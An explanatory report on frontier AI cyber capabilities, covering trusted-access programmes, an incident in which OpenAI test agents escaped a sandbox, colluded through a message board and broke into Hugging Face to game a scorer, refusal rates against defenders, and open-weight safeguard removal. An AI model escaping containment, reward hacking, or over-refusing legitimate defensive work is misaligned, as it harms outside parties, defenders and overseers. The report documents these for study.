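| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, sorting and validating vulnerabilities | Penetration testing, red teaming, building exploits and offensive tools | Testing critical infrastructure, researching the most severe techniques |
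| Approved users | No default limit for organisations; one person for an individual | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Login and security | Multi-factor login; API keys that last at most seven days | Phishing-resistant login, organisation-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks | The Red Team rules plus single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

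Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity besides the password. An API key is a secret string that lets a program use an account, so a thief who copies one may not need a password. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will require phishing-resistant login and ban long-lived keys. Anthropic already requires Red Team and Specialized customers on its developer console to turn off API keys.

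In every tier, Anthropic forbids mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. It also keeps its safeguards for other fields, such as biology.

Participants in all three tiers must let Anthropic retain their data, unless their organisation already has an exemption for the Mythos or Fable models. A planned system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards will let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control, but it isn't generally available yet.

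A competent and honest firm could also be ineligible because of where it operates or whom it works for. According to an earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic considers whether a government could compel an organisation to hand over its access, and whether somebody might divert the model to another use. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

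Riley reports that Google took a similar approach in September, when it gave vetted defenders first access to Gemini 4 Argon.

### Three applicants

An **independent researcher** with a long record of reporting security flaws would apply to Anthropic for Defense Access, the only tier open to individuals. The researcher would need a paid plan, photo ID and a description of the work, and could expect an answer in about two days. Once approved, the researcher could analyse malware, check whether suspected flaws are real and take part in bug bounties, in which companies pay people who report flaws. Anthropic counts bug bounty work as internal use if the researcher does it independently and not for a client.

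Even with a good track record, the researcher could not use the model for penetration testing or exploit development. This restriction is awkward because a working exploit is often the best proof that a flaw is real. Anthropic lets Defense users validate vulnerabilities but reserves exploit development for Red Team Access.

Under these rules, a testing firm can support an application for Red Team Access with a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, but a researcher with the same credit can't apply for that tier as an individual. Forming a company might help, but the credit would have to be in the company's name. Without such a credit or other accepted proof, the company would have to be at least a year old and employ at least two testers with recognised certificates.

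A **penetration-testing firm** would apply for Red Team Access. Besides a CVE credit, it could cite a testing accreditation or full membership in FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, though heavy demand has slowed reviews. While the firm waits, it receives Defense Access if it qualifies. After approval, up to 75 members of the team named in its application could use the model to write exploits and imitate attackers.

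The initial approval lets a testing firm's staff use the model only on the firm's own systems. To use it on clients' networks, the firm must apply again for each service it sells, which takes about another week. If Anthropic agrees, the firm's staff can run the model on a client's systems and give the client a finished report, but the client can't send requests to the model or see its raw answers. Even with the client's consent, the firm can't use the model for a denial-of-service attack. A firm that serves customers without approval can be removed from the programme.

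A **tester of power-grid systems** might need Specialized Access. The organisation would have to show that it is authorised to test these systems and explain what work it can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government and doesn't promise a decision date. During the review, it would give the organisation any lower tier of access it qualifies for. With full approval, up to 25 people could test grid systems and study the most severe techniques, but they could not use the model to damage equipment. If the organisation tests grids for utilities it doesn't own, it would also need approval for client work.

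Working for an electricity company isn't enough to qualify. Anthropic expects most infrastructure operators to use Defense Access, since their security staff detect and repair problems and don't usually attack control systems.

### Private gatekeepers

Trusted access gives AI companies considerable power over the security industry. A testing firm still waiting for approval has to compete with firms that already have it. Some applicants also compete with the company that reviews their applications, because OpenAI and Anthropic both sell products that search code for flaws.

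Limits on client work add to this power. OpenAI bars ordinary Daybreak customers from building their access into anything they sell, and directs firms that want to do so to a partner programme. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names participants such as Accenture, IBM, KPMG, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and the smaller specialists NCC Group and SpecterOps. These firms' customers benefit from the model but have no direct access to it. Anthropic accepts applications for managed services and some defensive products, but not yet for products that let customers prompt the model.

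The companies say they want broad access. OpenAI makes "democratizing" cyber defence the first part of its action plan, and under its terms a purchase or contract doesn't guarantee approval. Anthropic says it wants to reach defenders "as widely as we responsibly can". More usefully, it publishes a detailed list of evidence for each kind of applicant, so a small firm can see what it lacks. OpenAI's published criteria are vaguer, and a rejected firm would struggle to dispute a judgement about its value to the "ecosystem".

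AI companies probably need some discretion, since an impostor could use a complete set of rules to learn exactly what to forge. But that is not a reason for the same company to both make the decision and hear complaints about it. At Anthropic, a rejected applicant's main remedy is to reapply, preferably with stronger evidence.

### Small teams and open-source maintainers

Small teams face two obstacles, cost and eligibility, and the companies have done more about cost. On its *Daybreak* page, OpenAI offers $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to local governments, community banks, nonprofits, open-source maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure. The company has also committed $17 million in credits and direct support to open-source security. That effort includes Patch the Planet, a project with the security firm Trail of Bits. Experts check the models' findings on 65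 open-source projects before passing them on, so that volunteers don't have to sort through unconfirmed reports.

Credits don't change who is eligible. A maintainer working alone can get Daybreak Blue but can't apply for Red, so they can't get fewer refusals from OpenAI's newest models. Anthropic's Defense Access covers its newest Mythos model, but Pro plan subscribers have to buy extra usage credits to run it. Maintainers who only want to review and patch their project's own code may need neither programme, since both companies allow that work on their public models.

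The objection is stronger for small offensive security teams. Background checks, managed devices and a formal team are routine for a bank but expensive for three people who test websites. Anthropic makes some allowance for small firms by accepting a redacted test report or a client reference in place of an accreditation. It does not relax its security requirements for them, presumably because a stolen account is equally dangerous whatever the firm's size.

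### Clients' secrets in the logs

When a tester uses a hosted model on a client's network, the requests may contain private code, passwords and descriptions of flaws that nobody has fixed. If the AI company keeps those requests, anyone who steals them could use them to break into the client's network, so the client has to trust the AI company's security as well as the tester's.

Anthropic keeps the data to monitor for misuse, which is fair. But the exemption from retention covers internal use, so a testing firm apparently can't rely on it for client work, where confidentiality matters most. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards may help by moving the records to storage that the customer controls. Until it is available, a firm that has promised a client not to share data with third parties may have to leave the client's systems out of the programme or use an open-weight model on its own computers.

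### Stolen accounts and dishonest users

Vetted accounts are attractive targets because a thief can use a model with fewer safeguards under a trusted user's name. Security keys, short-lived API keys and approved networks make theft harder. Limits on the number of users also help. If an organisation on Anthropic's developer console exceeds the limit for Red Team or Specialized Access, all its workspaces lose access until the number of users is back within the limit.

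These measures do little about an approved user who turns dishonest. Identity checks establish who someone is, and certificates establish that they have the skill to attack a system, but neither shows what they will do later. The companies rely on monitoring to catch such people and on having their real names to deter them. That may deter a freelance criminal, but probably not a state intelligence service that can set up a genuine company.

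Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 of the accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. That number isn't a misuse rate for vetted users. OpenAI's and Anthropic's programme terms don't include such a rate, any cases of misuse by approved users or the share of applicants accepted. Anthropic's stated waiting times are targets rather than actual waits, and OpenAI's terms set no target.

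Before the October changes, Anthropic said that it expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly" and that approved users might still find legitimate work blocked. Without figures, outsiders can't tell how often either happens, or whether a stricter check would keep out more attackers than honest researchers.

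## What happens when safeguards cannot tell a defender from an attacker?

Trusted access helps only those who enrol before they need it. Everyone else faces safeguards that assess requests by their text. In July 2026, AI agents that turned out to be OpenAI's own escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers publish and download AI models and datasets. When the company's staff tried to investigate with closed models, the safeguards blocked them.

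### From a sealed test to a real break-in

OpenAI was running the agents on ExploitGym, the exploit-building benchmark, in an isolated sandbox meant to keep them off the internet. To measure their full capabilities, OpenAI had reduced their trained refusals and omitted the classifiers it runs on its public service. The agents could still reach an internal service that supplied software packages.

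OpenAI had earlier warnings about that service. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that in May, agents in training used it to leave each other notes and to reach the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged activity from an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, staff looking into an outage found that agents had taken administrator control of the service. OpenAI took the service offline and closed the routes the agents had used. It resumed cyber tests on 7 July, and agents found another way out the next day.

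Once online, the agents found exposed login credentials. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these and flaws in Hugging Face's software to get into its production systems, where they took more credentials and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models or datasets.

OpenAI (2026) first explained that the agents were after the benchmark's solutions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. The three, from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for six days and received over a thousand transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages, and that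 about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks. The agents' written reasoning showed that they knew the attack was out of scope and unethical.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort alerts. It made the intrusion public on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). At that point it did not know who was responsible and had reported the matter to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to examine its ExploitGym runs. On 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. OpenAI announced its part in the incident on 21 July. The Decoder noted that at least a week had passed between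 the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's realisation that its models were responsible.

### What the filters saw

Hugging Face's investigators had a log of more than 17,000 events. They wanted AI agents to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. They first sent the material to closed models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests.

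The log was full of real attack commands and exploit code, which is exactly what a filter meant to catch attackers looks for. The text doesn't show whether the sender wrote the commands or found them on a hacked server. The sender could explain, but an attacker could give the same explanation. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports that in recent breaches attackers had tricked models into believing they were doing legitimate defence work. Accepting such explanations will therefore let some attackers through, but a filter that ignores them will also block some responders.

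*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that refusals can block harmless defensive work and still miss malicious requests whose purpose is disguised. It proposes that developers assess each request on five properties: how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how risky that attack would be, how technically complex the request is, how much the answer would help defenders, and how often legitimate users make such requests. Hugging Face's request would probably do well on this test, since a timeline of a past attack is very useful to the victim and much less useful to anyone else. A request to explain how each command worked would be harder to judge, because the answer could teach someone to repeat the attack.

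### How often models refuse defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse defenders, using 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was therefore legitimate, and any refusal was a false refusal. The study covered three models from 2024. It used software to search the answers for typical refusal phrases, and also counted deflections and uselessly vague advice as refusals.

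| Conversations | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| *By model* | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (open-weight) | 6.6% |
| *By task* | |
| System hardening (removing weak settings) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. They also refused 21.8% of requests in which students said the work was authorised, compared with 11.6% of those in which they didn't. When Campbell and colleagues removed the statements about authorisation from the same requests, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, so the statements themselves probably caused much of the difference. Models may have learned to refuse such requests because attackers often claim to be authorised.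 Students may also have mentioned authorisation mostly when asking for something sensitive, which would explain some of the difference.

The study reports a 50% refusal rate for requests that had both an attack-related word and a claim of authorisation. The other published rates imply that this group included only about ten conversations, so the figure deserves little weight.

The models refused none of the students' log-analysis requests, yet Hugging Face's responders couldn't get closed models to analyze logs. The students' requests were single messages, presumably with far less attack code than a log of 17,000 events. A study can therefore find no false refusals for a task that still triggers the safeguards in a serious incident.

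The 12.2% figure is also a poor guide to current services. The study tested models that are now two years old and examined only their answers, whereas developers now also run separate classifiers. GPT-5.6 Sol completed almost none of OpenAI's advanced test requests under its public safeguards, which suggests that newer models can be very restrictive. However, those requests were much closer to real attacks than most of the students' requests.

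False refusals may matter more as defenders hand work to agents. A student who gets a refusal can rephrase the question, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent might skip the step and report the job as done, leaving a system exposed. The concern is plausible, but they didn't test agents.

Developers say they are trying to reduce the problem. OpenAI says it trains its models to refuse harmful requests or respond to them safely, while remaining helpful for education and defence. It also concedes that no system can completely prevent misuse "without severely impacting defensive uses". Daybreak Blue and Anthropic's Defense Access now cover incident response, but only for enrolled responders.

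### Would trusted access have been enough?

By 21 July OpenAI had added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, but Hugging Face had already analysed the log with the open-weight model GLM-5.2. Earlier enrolment probably would not have solved the problem, for several reasons.

The blocked models may not have been OpenAI's. Hugging Face doesn't name them, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says they were Claude Opus and Fable, without giving a source. If that is right, OpenAI's programme would have helped only if the responders had switched to OpenAI's models. Anthropic's own programme covered Opus but not Fable at the time.

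Enrolment also didn't guarantee that the model would answer. OpenAI's programme still left some safeguards on in July, and a log full of working exploits might have triggered them. Applying during the emergency would also have taken time. The intruders did most of their work over a weekend, and even now Anthropic aims to decide on applications to its quickest tier in two days.

Earlier enrolment would probably have made closed models more useful to the responders, but even perfect access would not have kept the evidence in-house. The log referred to stolen credentials, and sending it to a closed model would have put them on another company's servers. Hugging Face could have replaced the credentials first to make them harmless, but it needed the analysis partly to find out which ones the intruder had touched.

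### A model on the defender's own machines

Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so no provider could block the requests and the data never left the company. It estimates that it did in hours what would usually take days. It advises other defenders to choose and test a capable self-hosted model before an incident happens. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), a guide on Hugging Face's website, gives the same advice to every enterprise security team.

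The incident supports this advice fairly well, at least for reading logs. GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models at attacking simulated networks, but it was good enough to work out what an attacker had done. It is unclear how much better a closed model would have been, since the blocked ones never produced an analysis to compare. Hugging Face also had suitable hardware and staff who work with open-weight models every day, while a hospital or a small retailer has neither. It could rent servers, but would again have to trust another company with its logs.

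Hugging Face's monitoring had already raised the alarm when GLM-5.2 helped to establish what had happened and which credentials needed replacing. Some coverage gave the model too much credit, including an AsiaOne report that Hugging Face had used it "to rein in a rogue agent". The attack was also fading on its own. Wijk and colleagues found that activity had dropped significantly by the morning of 12 July, because many of the agents' runs had ended and the attack had produced little that helped them trick the scorer.

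People disagree about what this implies for closed models. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", but its co-founder Clement Delangue said on X that all defenders need more powerful models "without restrictions, especially open ones". His company's business depends on open models, so he has an interest in that conclusion. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told AsiaOne that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers can still get capable models creates "an asymmetric disadvantage".

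Olejnik's argument is serious, but this break-in is a poor example of it. The attackers were closed models whose own developer had reduced their safeguards. When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it assumed that the attacker was using either an open-weight model or a closed one whose safeguards someone had bypassed. OpenAI says that the protections on its public service would have flagged the dangerous activity. Tests in which open-weight models complete attacks on simulated networks are better evidence for the asymmetry.

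### Tests that endanger outsiders

Neither Hugging Face nor the others affected by OpenAI's test had agreed to take part. OpenAI found that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. The agents relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another and only read from the other two.

Developers can't avoid the danger by testing with every safeguard on, because a classifier that blocks exploits also stops a test from measuring whether the model can write them, as happened in Anthropic's evaluation of Fable 5. Developers can still measure how well an agent writes exploits while telling it to stay within bounds, or while having a monitor read its reasoning and alert staff.

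OpenAI's test lacked several of these protections. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that using the harness and instructions from its public products could reduce agents' tendency to attack systems outside the task by a factor of more than 100. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. These results are encouraging, though OpenAI already knew what had gone wrong when it produced them.

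Reduced cyber safeguards don't fully explain what happened either. In May, an agent in a training run tried to get around its network limits because it needed some linked files to fill in a spreadsheet. Another used a Hugging Face user's exposed token to look for a missing protein database. Neither task was about hacking. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded such workarounds, and that they became more common during one of the training runs used to produce the model that led the attack.

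Impossible tasks made this worse. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved in OpenAI's tests. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to start probing its sandbox. Removing broken tasks and limiting how long agents can work would therefore reduce the risk, although developers need some long runs to find out what a persistent attacker could achieve.

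Other developers' models also cheat in tests. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, AISI found in July that all five leading models it examined tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations, at rates of 8 to 14%. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked a system other than its target in about half of its cheating runs. The sandbox determines whether such an attack reaches a real company.

OpenAI has since changed how it runs tests and training. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger isolation for any work that runs code written by a model, and network controls meant to ensure that a single compromised service can't open a path to the internet. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If the monitor detects a likely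 breach of a critical boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, its main safety document. OpenAI's previous monitoring had focused on the training runs and internal uses the company considered most dangerous, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools.

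These are one company's rules for its own laboratory. Outside researchers who test a model with fewer safeguards create a similar risk and have to build their own containment, usually with far less money and staff. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US Congress introduced on 23 July, cites the Hugging Face break-in as an example of the danger. It would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models and to report certain serious incidents. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the reporting duty applies only to events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Read literally, that wording could exempt the Hugging Face break-in.

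## What do open weights offer researchers, and what risks come with releasing them?

Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in because Z.ai, the Chinese company that developed the model, had published its weights. Z.ai had no way to give the model to investigators while keeping it from intruders. People who favour open weights think releasing them helps defenders more than attackers. Their opponents doubt this, and point out that a developer can't take the model back if releasing it turns out to be a mistake.

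### What researchers gain

Researchers who run a model on their own hardware can keep clients' code and other sensitive data there, but the hardware is expensive. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, has 320 billion parameters, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion, so neither fits on an ordinary office computer.

Downloaded weights also stay the same, which lets other people repeat an experiment. The developer of a closed model can update it, change the filters around it or retire it. Campbell and colleagues measured how often models refuse defenders. Someone repeating that work could still download Llama 3.3 70B, one of the models they tested, but Anthropic has retired another, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from its API. A fixed model is particularly useful for testing a defence against hijacking, because the researcher knows that only the defence changed between runs.

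Researchers who have a model's weights can look inside it for the causes of its behaviour. In 2024, Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internal machinery could determine whether it refused a request (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). Safety researchers learned from this how fragile trained refusals are. The same work provided the scientific basis for a popular way of removing refusals, so research on a model's internals is also dual-use.

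Finally, when a model runs on a researcher's own machine, no provider can refuse a request or withdraw the service halfway through a project. Hugging Face's blocked analysis is the best-known case. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter from DeepLearning.AI, describes a more ordinary one, in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused a software team's security requests, including a scan of a program called OpenWorker. An open-weight model may refuse too, but its user can retrain it or switch to another version.

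### The industry letter and the Open Secure AI Alliance

Many companies backed these arguments within days of OpenAI's admission that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. On Friday 24 July 2026, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of others signed an open letter supporting open-weight AI. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports that Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, even though they offer mostly closed models. Anthropic did not sign.

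The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts many open-source projects, also signed the letter. Its *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) summarises the letter's position that governments should respond to the risks of open weights by strengthening the open ecosystem rather than prohibiting releases. The foundation adds its own arguments that open weights give more people access to advanced models, strengthen competition, and let users keep control of their data and the systems they build.

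On Monday 27 July, NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop and share open tools for securing software and agents. The Linux Foundation named 37 partners that day. The list in NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* has since grown to more than 100, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mozilla, Hugging Face and security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai are not on it, although the alliance's main example of a successful defence used a Z.ai model.

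The alliance mainly argues that defenders should not depend on "a few opaque systems". If a hospital and its suppliers all rely on one closed model, an outage or a badly tuned filter could affect them all at once. NVIDIA wants policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities" and warns that blanket restrictions would concentrate power in a few providers.

The Linux Foundation also compares open weights to open-source software, which became trustworthy because anyone could inspect it and fix its flaws. The analogy is only partly convincing, because nobody can yet read a model's weights the way a programmer reads source code. Users of open-source software also generally want security fixes, whereas someone who downloads a model for attacks has no reason to install an update that makes it refuse to help.

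Much of what the alliance shares doesn't depend on open weights either. NVIDIA contributed NOOA, a framework that makes agents easier to test and audit, and Microsoft has a harness in which several agents look for exploitable bugs and debate what they find. People can inspect and improve a harness whether the model inside it is open or closed. The case for publishing the weights of the most capable models therefore has to rest on benefits that only weights provide.

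The companies' positions mostly match their commercial interests. Axios points out that NVIDIA sells more chips when there are more models to run, while OpenAI and Anthropic make money from models that only they control. This doesn't make either side wrong, and OpenAI is a poor fit for the pattern because it signed. But OpenAI and Google kept their strongest models closed after signing, so a signature is weak evidence of what a company will release.

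### What a developer gives up

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that capable open-weight models are hard to control because nobody can revoke or update them after release. The Linux Foundation concedes this and adds that modified versions can be difficult to trace. NVIDIA accepts that people may weaken a model's safeguards or use it for attacks, but says these risks "are not unique to open systems" and that closed weights won't stop determined attackers.

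NVIDIA is right that attackers misuse closed models, as the group behind the espionage campaign of September 2025 did. But Anthropic could ban that group's accounts, which the developer of a downloaded model can't do. Amodei's argument is mainly about how anyone can respond once misuse has happened, while NVIDIA's reply addresses whether it will happen.

Open release also moves responsibility for containing an agent to whoever runs it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3 escaped a test sandbox in August to look for a benchmark's answers online.

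### Models stripped of safeguards

Models that don't refuse requests are easy to find. Stokel-Walker reported in Transformer in November that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", which indicates that their safeguards have been removed. Abliteration alters a model's weights to remove its tendency to refuse. In May, the US public radio station WYSU (2026) put the number of abliterated models alone at over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024.

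Neither figure measures how many people use these models for attacks. One model can appear many times in different sizes and formats, and uploaders may exaggerate how thoroughly they have removed refusals. Removing refusals can make a model worse at other tasks. Still, a tenfold increase in about two years suggests that removing them has become routine.

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but a model without refusals wasn't necessarily designed for any of those things. In early October the platform took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber use. Its creator still offered other unrestricted models there in November, including a GLM-5.3 version that supposedly refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Another uploader described a GLM-5.3 version as "built for offensive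 cybersecurity" and claimed that it had produced working ransomware in testing. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it removed one model and left others. NVIDIA, the leading company in the alliance, has bought the platform and so now has to decide which models to allow.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a tool for removing refusals, says the resulting model is simply "an answering machine". *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports that Weidmann believes most of the demand comes from legitimate research. This is partly plausible, since penetration testers need models that will write exploits, and OpenAI and Anthropic supply such models to organisations they have vetted. But Weidmann has no obvious way to know what most downloaders want.

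Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that unrestricted models help professionals investigate vulnerabilities, but he also calls them "a natural magnet for the bad guys" and suggests that Hugging Face reconsider how freely it distributes them. Skilled criminals could remove a model's restrictions themselves, so stricter hosting rules would mostly affect people who lack the skill or patience. This would probably still help to a limited extent, given how much an agent can now do for an inexperienced attacker. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, goes further and thinks the benefits of unrestricted models don't outweigh the risks. Arditi, who is "a bit torn", wants research into ways of customising models without removing nearly every restriction.

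Some customers can use uncensored models without downloading them. In September, Abliteration.ai began selling access to models that don't refuse requests so that defenders could imitate attackers, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. The company offered customers a moderation layer for setting their own limits but had not yet introduced robust identity checks.

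### Estimating the worst case before release

People will strip the refusals from an open-weight model, so a developer that tests it with refusals intact will underestimate what an attacker could do with it. OpenAI tried to correct for this in August 2025, before it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took the role of a well-equipped attacker and trained versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a process they called malicious fine-tuning. They then measured what those versions could do.

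They compared the modified gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with open-weight models that anyone could already download. OpenAI had rated o3 below the "High" level of its risk framework in both fields, so if the modified gpt-oss did worse than o3, it was presumably below that level too. They used the comparison with open-weight models to estimate how much the release would add to what attackers already had.

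The modified gpt-oss did worse than o3. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than existing open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI said these findings contributed to its decision to release the weights.

This was a fairly demanding test, because OpenAI had more expertise and computing power than nearly any attacker. But attackers can work on a released model for years, using harnesses and training methods that didn't exist when the developer tested it. OpenAI also set the danger threshold, ran the test and made the decision, although it asked outside experts to review its methods.

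Comparing each new model with existing open-weight models can also miss the cumulative effect of many small advances. If every developer releases a model slightly more capable than the last one, each can truthfully say that its release adds little. Within a year or two, open-weight models could advance a long way without anyone having assessed the overall change.

AISI has since endorsed worst-case testing. Its *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes measuring what a model can do after malicious fine-tuning as a crucial step for open-weight releases, and recommends giving auditors full access to the model.

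### Testing since gpt-oss

Government testers have examined at least one leading open-weight model before its weights were released. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 appeared on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot released the weights, according to the news site Forkast. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model's safeguards did not block exploit development or offensive operations. The published scores are for Kimi K3 itself, not a version trained further for attacks, so they are closer to a baseline than a worst case. Moonshot had announced the release date before the results appeared, which left little time to act on them.

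Z.ai was more cautious with GLM-5.3, which it had specifically trained to find vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August Z.ai said the model was so good at this that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. During that time, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. Z.ai then released the weights under the permissive MIT licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the restrictions before release as temporary guardrails, in contrast to the standing registration requirements of OpenAI and Anthropic. On 17 August, less than a month after OpenAI signed the industry letter, its president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art.

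The two weeks may have helped the partners prepare, but did not produce durable safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards on. In separate tests, a version of GLM-5.3 with its safety restrictions removed complied with every harmful request.

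Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working exploits for known browser flaws in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in April. CAISI had already rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but they acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can benefit defenders too.

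Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, replied that more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. He thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, which implied that visible damage would come quickly. It is weaker evidence that misuse is rare, because attacks with downloaded models are hard to trace and a serious intrusion can go unnoticed for more than a month.

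### Removing dangerous material from training

A developer can also try to make the model less dangerous by leaving harmful material out of its training data. An attacker then has to teach the model the missing ability, which takes more data, money and skill than removing its refusals.

AISI, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford found that filtering a model's training data could protect it against malicious fine-tuning over ten times more effectively than defences added later, without a significant loss of performance. They tested this on dangerous biology knowledge, which a developer can separate from most of what a model needs to know. Cyber skills are harder to separate because they overlap heavily with programming.

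Moonshot tried a version of this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed cyber-related data and practice environments from the model's training but kept general coding skills, as *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports. Its stated aim was not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Constantin gives the scores on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

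| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The cuts raised the share of tasks the model failed from 9.5% to 19%, but they removed only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. The released model still performed comparably to Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's later tests.

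Moonshot's method probably explains part of this result. Kimi, Moonshot's product site, describes K3.1 Pro as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training. Moonshot therefore appears to have filtered only the additional training data, which would have left Kimi K3's existing knowledge of hacking in place. The biology experiment filtered the model's initial training data, so Moonshot's result isn't a fair test of that approach. General coding practice may also have taught the model much of what was in the filtered material.

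The filtering apparently did little harm to ordinary programming. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Filtering is therefore an attractive middle course between full release and none, since the developer can still publish a competitive product. Moonshot argues that open weights help more organisations check their own software, including old systems that receive little attention, but a model with weaker exploit skills will presumably be worse at helping these defenders confirm which flaws are dangerous.

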